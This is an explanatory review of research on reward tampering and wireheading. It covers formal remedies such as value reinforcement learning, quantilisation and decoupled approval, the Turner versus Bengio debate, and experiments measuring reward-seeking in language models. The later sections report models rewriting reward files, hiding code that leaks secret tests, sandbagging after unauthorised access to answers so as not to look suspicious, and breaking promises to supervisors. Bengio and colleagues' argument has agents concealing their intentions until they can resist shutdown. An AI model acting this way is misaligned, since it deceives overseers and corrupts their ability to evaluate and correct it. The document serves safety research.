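In chess, the judge might issue 1 when the agent wins, −1 when it loses and 0 otherwise. If the agent has left its sensors alone, d_s returns the inner reward unchanged. If it has fixed its reward sensor at 1, d_s returns 1 whatever the judge issues. For simplicity, the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

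The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, covers what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there, including the effects of any tampering. The second, C, covers what the judge wants. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, which also tells the agent what an honest judge would probably issue:

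C(r | s) = Σ C(u), over all u with u(s) = r

When the agent observes a reward, it discards every utility function that would have given a different reward. It then scores the state with the functions that remain.

This is not enough to prevent wireheading. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that simply maximises expected utility after updating chooses exactly as a reward-seeking agent does. Once the agent has observed a reward of 1, every utility function it still considers possible gives the state a score of 1, so an agent that fakes the reward also fakes the evidence that the state is good.

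They therefore restrict the agent's actions. It may take action a only if, for every state s with B(s | a) > 0 and every reward r:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Wherever the action might lead, the agent must expect to observe each reward exactly as often as it would expect an honest judge to issue it.

In one example, the agent can reach either a neutral chess position or a lost one, and isn't sure whether the judge wants it to win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0.

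| Action | Reward the agent expects to observe | Reward it expects from the judge | Value without the restriction | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 1 | No |

Without the restriction, the agent would lose on purpose and fix its sensor. With it, the agent stays neutral.

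The restriction works because it stops the agent from predicting which way its own beliefs will move. For any allowed action, the average of the agent's possible later beliefs equals its present belief:

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u), summing over r

The value of an allowed action then simplifies to:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summing over s and u

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it, but it can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

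Some harmless delusions remain possible. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the judge would have issued 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter write that the agent could also lose with a sensor that swaps 1 and −1, but this doesn't follow from their definition. With the swap, the agent would assign probability 2/3 to receiving a reward of 1, but only 1/3 to the judge issuing 1. The restriction is therefore somewhat stricter than they describe, and the theorem still holds.

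### What value reinforcement learning asks of designers

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four delusion functions. The first delusion function left the reward unchanged, the second reversed its sign, the third always returned −3 and the fourth always returned 3. The model had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, and the agents could go directly to any state. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's allowed actions led only to states without delusion.

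Designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering or find the part of the agent's model that represents its sensors, but they have to make B and C agree in every delusion-free state. If the two differ even slightly, the equation fails and the agent may have no allowed actions. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one allowed action exists, and leave open how well the method would work if B and C agreed only approximately.

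To get this agreement, they suggest calculating C from the agent's predictions in a few states where the designers know the reward signal is true. The number of such states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough. With a million utility functions and seven rewards, designers would need at least 142,858. The calculation assumes that the list of utility functions is finite.

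The list must also exclude utility functions that assign high utility to delusion. One such function is "the observed reward is high". Every reward the agent observes is consistent with it, whether or not the agent has tampered with the reward signal, so no evidence can count against it. Everitt and Hutter note that such functions might have too little prior weight to matter, but they don't prove it.

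Finally, they assume that rewards are correct unless the agent deliberately falsifies them, so neither the theorem nor the experiment covers rewards that are wrong for some other reason.

### Rewards that are wrong by accident

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) drops that last assumption. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot didn't plan this fault and may not recognize it as a fault.

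They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. They then give each state a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. Each state has a corruption function that turns its true reward into its observed reward. In the shower, this function turns every true reward into 1. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that the framework covers wireheading, side effects, avoiding supervision and faulty sensors.

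Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew from the start which world it was in. Their first result, a no-free-lunch theorem, is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

A constructed case with two rooms shows why. The robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Two worlds fit these observations:

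| Room | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot has 100 steps and spends n of them in the shower. Its true reward is n in world 1 and 100 − n in world 2, while the best possible total is 100 in both. Its regret is 100 − n in world 1 and n in world 2, and the larger of these is at least 50. A robot that always stays in one room has a worst-case regret of 100. More experience doesn't help, because the two worlds always look the same. The general proof also replaces every true reward x with 1 − x and changes the corruption so that the observations stay the same.

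The theorem is unsurprising, since it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. The second negative result is more informative because Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats it as evidence and maximises expected true reward. In some sets of possible worlds, both agents lose almost all the true reward they could have earned. With ten states that might be corrupt, their regret approaches 0.9 per step.

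The second agent fails because it eventually settles on one state. In some other world, the agent would make the same observations, but that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has the highest. Two corrupt states are enough to construct such a world. The agent uses its evidence correctly, but none of it distinguishes the two worlds.

### Asking about a state from somewhere else

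In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues study "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms is corrupt, and that true rewards are either 0 or 1. With ordinary feedback, observing a 0 in the kitchen and a 1 in the shower rules out only one possibility, that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. If the robot can ask about both rooms from either room and gets the same answers each time, those answers could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so it can conclude that the shower is worth 1. If the answers differ, it at least knows that one of the rooms is corrupt.

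Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for every state, one of two conditions holds:

- It can observe the state's reward from a place that the designers have made safe.
- It can observe the reward from more than 2q places, where at most q places are corrupt.

The second condition is that correct reports form a majority. For example, if at most three places are corrupt, reports from seven places always include at least four correct ones. The regret per step of the agent that treats reward as evidence then falls to zero. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every report, and the upper bound on the expected time can be very large. In a world with ten states and four actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other in at most five steps on average, the bound is about 21 billion steps. A more sensible way of exploring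 would presumably be much faster.

Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies either condition only if there is no corruption. Careful human evaluations could satisfy the first, if the agent receives them after returning to a secure laboratory. Stories could satisfy the second, because people can tell stories about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the true reward by watching a person act, is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one example, the person wants to leave a state but succeeds only half the time, and the agent's faulty sensors always show the person trying to stay. The agent would see the same thing if the person wanted to stay and failed half the time. If the agent considers faulty sensors unlikely, it concludes that the person likes the state,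 so the agent stays there forever.

### Choosing at random among well-rewarded states

An agent that has only ordinary rewards can still reduce its losses by accepting a state with a high enough observed reward instead of seeking the highest. Everitt and colleagues adapt Jessica Taylor's idea of quantilisation to do this. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

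Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.968. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 32 states to meet the threshold. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.968 per step. An agent that always chose the state with the highest observed reward might pick the corrupt one every time.

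A higher threshold raises the reward from an honest state but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and it guarantees that:

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Highest possible regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
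| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one still spends most of its time in the corrupt state, especially if many actions lead there.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in AIXIjs on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, and with a "softmax" version that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last row is calculated from the definition of the quantilising agent.

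| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Quantilising, by definition | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning appeared to do very well when judged by its observed reward, which averaged about 0.92. Quantilisation earned much more true reward when there were several goal tiles, though results varied widely between runs.

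With one goal tile, no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles and should give the same average. But the measured averages fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rose, which suggests that the program only approximated the agent in the theorem. The grid also doesn't meet the theorem's condition that high rewards are common. The experiment therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the bound.

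The rarer deliberate wireheading is among the well-rewarded options, the better quantilisation would work against it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading may be rare, because overriding a sensor can take a very particular sequence of actions. They also describe a version of quantilisation for worlds where the agent can't stay in one place, but consider it unsuitable for practical use.

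They leave the delusion box itself as an open problem. Their corruption functions never change, but an agent that builds a delusion box changes the corruption by its own actions. They also assume the agent always knows its true state, which a delusion box could hide.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into algorithms for training neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks a person how much they approve of the second. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the answer.

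In this constructed example, the person's honest approval is 0.6 for working and 0.1 for tampering. Tampering adds 10 to the feedback at that step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action being judged | Average feedback in ordinary training | Average feedback with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Tamper | 10.1 | 5.1 |

In ordinary training, tampering raises its own score. With decoupled approval, it raises the average scores of tampering and working equally, by 5, so working still scores 0.5 higher. This holds even if the person doesn't notice the tampering or know that it is possible.

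The method works only if tampering adds the same amount to every answer. If the agent could make the person approve specifically of tampering, the lead would disappear. If the agent replaced every answer with the same number, it would have nothing to learn from. The person must also foresee the long-term effects of each action, because the agent considers only immediate approval.

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithms in a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, but REALab has no such channel. For example, it can store the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Tampering therefore consists of ordinary physical actions, unlike in the maze experiments. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval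 avoided it and still did their task well.

### How a diagram exposes an incentive

One alternative to changing how the agent learns is to secure its reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that preventing wireheading requires architectures in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that isolation and encryption would probably fail against a sufficiently capable agent. It instead uses causal influence diagrams to find designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

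In a causal influence diagram, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. Arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. Even with such a path, there may be no incentive, because the effect might be zero.

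Sometimes a variable can affect the agent's rewards only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is then to make it more informative.

The diagrams separate two kinds of tampering:

- Tampering with the reward function changes how the system scores what it sees. The path is action → reward function → reward.
- Tampering with the reward function's input changes what the system sees. The path is action → sensors → observation → reward.

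*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* classes the delusion box as input tampering because its version of the box encloses the reward function. In Ring and Orseau's original version, the goal-seeking agent also tampers with the input, but the reward-seeking agent falsifies the reward itself. The paper classes interference with a reward function's output as tampering with the function, not as input tampering.

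### Remedies for tampering with the reward function

The paper's main example is a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Passing a square where the user stands corrects this error. Stepping on two other squares directly changes the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
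| Standard | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and foresees the effects of changing it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and ignores those effects | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward directly | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
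| Uses the reward function that a harmless policy would have led to | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third agents both lack the direct path from a changed reward function to the reward. The second still has an indirect path, in which its action affects the later reward function, which affects its later action, then the later state, and finally the reward. This path gives it the same reason to resist correction as the "realistic" agent in the earlier work on self-modification.

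The third agent plans as if it will keep using its present reward function, which also removes the longer path. Failing to anticipate changes to the function was a weakness in the earlier work, but here it makes the agent easy to correct. But the agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may have to undo its own work when the function changes.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

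The last two agents expect their goals to be corrected and plan for it. The direct learner treats the user's actions as evidence about a fixed intended reward that it can't change. Designers must specify a rule for how the intended reward leads to the user's behaviour, and the agent can't check this rule because it never observes that reward. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. The agent also has a reason to seek more information about the reward, possibly by interrogating the user against their will.

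The last agent estimates what reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It can learn by observation how the user changes the reward function, so designers don't have to specify this. But it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Both learning methods can also require a lot of computation.

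*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends entirely on background facts about its environment. If people can modify the process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking a parent" if the agent is supposed to learn that way. An agent that can steer its learning may accept a worse result under every possible reward function in order to push the learning in the direction it prefers.

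### Remedies for tampering with the input

In the second version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the full history of actions and observations. The reward function could give reward only while the agent follows a policy that reliably does the task, as in Dewey's method of imitating any agent. But designers who already knew such a policy could program it directly.

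The other remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs, as in Hibbard's model-based utility. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that a diamond is in the goal area. Its model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist changes to its model, even improvements. Designers can remove that reason by building an agent that ignores the effects of such changes, but they must then keep the reward function up to date with the model.

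An agent could combine the remedies for the two kinds of tampering by applying its present reward function to its present model's beliefs and ignoring the effects of later changes to either. Under the paper's assumptions, it would have no reason to tamper with the reward function or its input. The designers would still have to choose a reward function that described the task correctly.

### What must stay uncorrupted

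Each method tolerates some false signals because it relies on something else being correct.

| Method | What may be false | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | Any reward that the agent could choose to falsify | The agent's predictions, its prior over utility functions, and a few states known to be honest |
| Decoupled feedback | All reports from up to q places | The agent's knowledge of where it is, and reports from a safe place or a majority |
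| Quantilisation | The reward in up to q states | The agent's knowledge of where it is, and most of the high rewards |
| Decoupled approval | The level of all feedback | The differences between the answers about different actions |
| Direct learning of the reward | Some of the user's data | The rule that links the data to the intended reward |
| Reward function under a harmless policy | The reward function the agent actually has | The prediction of what the user would have done |
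| Rewards based on beliefs | Some observations | The agent's model, and the reward function's reading of it |

Decoupled feedback and quantilisation are the most vulnerable to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. If the box made a robot see the kitchen while it stood in the shower, the robot would record the shower's reward as the kitchen's. Majority voting doesn't help if the robot is wrong about which place each report came from.

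Value reinforcement learning and belief-based rewards have a better defence, because the agent can use its record of its own actions to discount an image it falsified. That defence could fail in the environments Orseau and Ring describe, which rewrite the agent's memory.

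## Whether the argument covers agents trained by reward

The arguments about reward-seeking agents share the premise that the agent chooses its actions by predicting how much reward they will bring. AIXI does this by definition, but a neural network trained with rewards may not. During training, the network produces an action, and a separate procedure uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, which changes how it acts later. The network may never receive the reward as an input.

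In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training procedures, an action that earns more reward than usual becomes more likely in similar situations, and one that earns less becomes less likely. In this constructed example, a cleaning robot earns 0.6 for sweeping and would earn 1 for opening its reward device. If it opens the device with probability p, the average push that training gives towards opening it is proportional to:

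p · (1 − p) · (1 − 0.6)

| Probability of opening the device | Average push towards opening it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 0 |

A robot that opened the device once in a million steps would have only about a 10% chance of opening it during 100,000 steps of training. AIXI would open the device at the first opportunity if its model predicted a reward of 1, even if it had never opened it before.

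This doesn't settle what a trained network will do when it first gets the chance to tamper, because training in one situation also changes behaviour in others. The dispute is about how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks that training an agent with reward will usually lead it to want something other than reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that policy-gradient training will not generally produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

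Turner's main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts rubbish in a bin. The network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so training strengthens whatever recognises rubbish, picks it up and carries it. If the AI later learns that the button triggers this strengthening, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, since training has never strengthened any thought about the button. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something pleasant that an agent would naturally want.

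An AI might think about reward early on and have those thoughts strengthened. Turner compares this to an AI that works in a blue room and comes to put rubbish away for the sake of blue walls. Either could happen, he argues, but someone who predicts it has to explain why. He does accept one route to reward-seeking. A person who eats pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, and then enjoys it, will act on such expectations more often.

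Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs require the agent to learn about every state, however remote or dangerous. If the proofs applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. Real agents cannot explore like that, because trying every action would soon destroy them. For the same reason, he advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. Olds's rats had already felt the current when they began to seek it.

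An AI that already wants rubbish put away also has a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would make the AI want something else. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues protects its utility function for the same reason. But the objection is about the agent's motive, and people could still lose control. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably still want to control the button, to stop anyone from changing its values.

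Turner accepts the conclusion about AIXI itself, which he says would kill people and wirehead forever unless its reward were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it improves.

### Reinterpreting past rewards

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, hold that the argument does cover agents trained by reward. They accept that an AI would presumably have no chance to tamper with its rewards during training, but argue that it could later work out where those rewards had come from.

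Bengio and colleagues compare an AI trained by reward to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once grown, the bear realises it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands, and loses interest in the tricks. An AI that understood computers could notice that each of its past successes ended with a high number in a certain memory location. Writing a high number there would then look like a way to succeed at every future task, including tasks it could not otherwise do. Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way for the AI to generalise.

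They think a trained agent would keep this motive after training ends, because it goes on acting to get the rewards it anticipates even if none arrive. They also expect the agent to hide its intentions until it can prevent people from switching it off. This would take a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, but they point out that AI companies are trying to build systems with that understanding.

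Bengio and colleagues describe the reasoning of a "reward-motivated agent", but Turner denies that training will produce one, and this is the argument's weak point. The bear in the analogy wanted fish before anyone trained it, whereas an AI that had learned to want clean floors could discover that a number in memory had followed every clean floor and still have no reason to want the number. Tampering is the correct generalisation in the sense that it fits all past rewards and would earn more in future, but training doesn't always find the generalisation that earns the most. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of each level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward.

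The argument is stronger for agents that have to discover what earns reward while they work, as Cohen expects advanced agents to do, and for agents that never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from the agent's own pursuit of its goals. If training stops before people start using the agent, only the pursuit continues, but in an agent that keeps learning both happen at once. Such an agent could tamper once for some unrelated reason, and the resulting reward would make it more likely to tamper again.

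### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give another reply that doesn't depend on a later insight. They expect training itself to favour models that think about their grader, the automated process that scores their work, because working out what the grader rewards is one strategy that earns high scores on many different tasks.

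Turner had already answered a version of this argument. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but this did not make spreading genes people's main goal. And if an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal.

The second answer requires a grader that makes no mistakes. Suppose a grader scores 95 of 100 programming tasks correctly but rewards a wrong solution in the other five. A model that always does what its designers intended earns 95 points, while one that works out what the grader rewards can earn 100. Training then favours the second model. But a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, might also earn the extra five points without a general interest in reward.

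Language models also differ from Turner's rubbish collector because, before any training with rewards, they have learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about graders and reward. Turner notes in his essay that this changes the starting point, and that he had not tried to analyse how. If a model already reasons about its grader and this helps it score well, his account implies that training will strengthen that reasoning.

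Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from the AI company Anthropic that this can happen. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so at least some computations about the grader helped the model earn reward. This is the kind of explanation Turner asked for, though it doesn't show that reward becomes a model's main goal.

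### What each side predicts

| Situation | Turner's account | Bengio and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering earned reward during training | The agent tampers | The agent tampers |
| The first safe chance to tamper comes after training | It pursues the goals it learned | It tampers, if it is capable enough |
| It could tamper, but people would notice | It pursues the goals it learned | It behaves well and waits |
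| It learns that its grader rewards something its designers don't want | Its behaviour changes little, unless training strengthened thoughts about the grader | It follows the grader |

Good behavior under supervision is therefore weak evidence for either account, as is repeating a trick that worked in training. Testing a highly capable agent by giving it a chance to tamper at no risk to itself would be reckless. A more practical test is to change what a present-day model believes about its grader.

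Reports about language models also tend to put three different things under one name:

| Finding | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed test | A program contains the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem | The work passes the test but fails the task |
| Altering the scoring | The model rewrites the file that computes its score | The model changes how its work will be scored |
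| Wanting reward for its own sake | The model gives up the task to get reward that serves no other purpose | The model keeps choosing reward when it conflicts with everything else it might want |

A model that exploits a test or edits a scoring file is not necessarily seeking reward. It may exploit the test because it misunderstood the task, or edit the file because similar edits earned reward before. The delusion-box argument applies only to agents that want reward, or at least act as if they do.

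### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when the grade a model gives its own work becomes its reward. It first sets out a formal condition in which rewards run from 0 to 1 and depend on what the agent observes, while the designers care about the true state of the world. One action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1. Actions that only do the task earn at most r on average, where r is below 1.

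If each future step counts γ times as much as the one before, always taking the manipulating action is worth:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Doing the task once, then manipulating forever, is worth at most:

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Manipulation is therefore better by at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the two values are 10 and 9.8. This is a special case of Statement 1 where the agent is certain that the delusion box exists and can use it immediately. The result identifies the best policy but does not establish whether training will produce it.

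The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external program scored the answers, using word overlap with a reference text for the summaries. Training ran for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- In the Control condition, the external score was the reward.
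- In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition.

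Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. The link with reward would account for the difference of about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method, since a good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low score. The sentiment results are smaller but cleaner, with inflation of about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the Honest condition.

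Mistral inflated its own grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. This is consistent with the formal result, because the model chooses its answer and its grade separately, and its reward depends only on the grade.

The study shows that models learn to control a reward channel when training allows it, but it doesn't show whether Turner or Bengio is right. The models were trained with REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. They gave a grade in every round, and high grades immediately earned high reward. Turner's account predicts that this training would strengthen the habit of giving high grades, whether or not the models had any concept of reward. A more informative experiment would train models in the Honest condition, tell them that their grades now set the reward, and check whether the grades rose before any further training.

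### Tampering that training did not directly teach

Denison and colleagues looked for that kind of carry-over in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then placed them in a new setting where they could rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models rewrote it without any training on that action, but in fewer than 1% of trials. Neither further training against gaming nor training to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

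*Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes that the files the models altered were not used in their actual training. The edits therefore could not have earned them any reward. The experiment is evidence about whether models alter their scoring, but their motive remains unclear. A model might have edited the file to get reward, believing the file was real, or it might have carried over a habit of gaming its tasks.

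Uuk and colleagues classify this experiment as reward hacking, and they rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They mainly question whether models would behave this way without such an artificial series of training tasks. They searched for studies only up to August 2025.

Later models have gamed their evaluations without training designed to teach this. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Højmark and colleagues also report that some versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through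 training often searched for and read their grader.

In another case, from Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. An agent maximising only its immediate score would have submitted the correct answers. This fits Bengio and colleagues' prediction that a reward-seeking agent would conceal what it was doing, but a model that had merely learned how human cheats behave might do the same.

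### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research tried to measure reward-seeking more directly. They consider a model more reward-seeking the more its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour.

Telling a model what its grader wants is unreliable, because the model may recognise a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained the model to believe that the grader had certain preferences, using thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described those preferences but never showed an AI acting on them.

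A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style because it assumes users like it too. The researchers therefore gave each model documents about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse.

They tested both copies in a situation where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The models came from an early and a late stage of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to develop o3, before any safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

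| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. The researchers also tested models from four stages of training on conflicts over neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

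Turner expected capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but less than about other things. In the late o3 model, however, beliefs about the grader outweighed both a promise and the supposed wishes of the company's leadership. This is the best evidence here against the idea that training with rewards leaves models largely indifferent to reward.

To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the measurement could identify which. It generally did for the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained. If the documents themselves favour the grader, the absolute figures could be too high, but this would not explain why the difference grew between the early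 and late stages. They measured this growth in a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, so other models may differ.

The same method links reward-seeking to altering the scoring. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. The table shows how far each model's choice of programming style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference, averaged over the three opposing parties.

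| Model | Original version | Version that learned to edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, they would not have become more responsive to which programming style a grader liked. Learning to alter the scoring seems to have made them more responsive to the grader in general. If Turner's objection is right, this kind of carry-over should be less likely.

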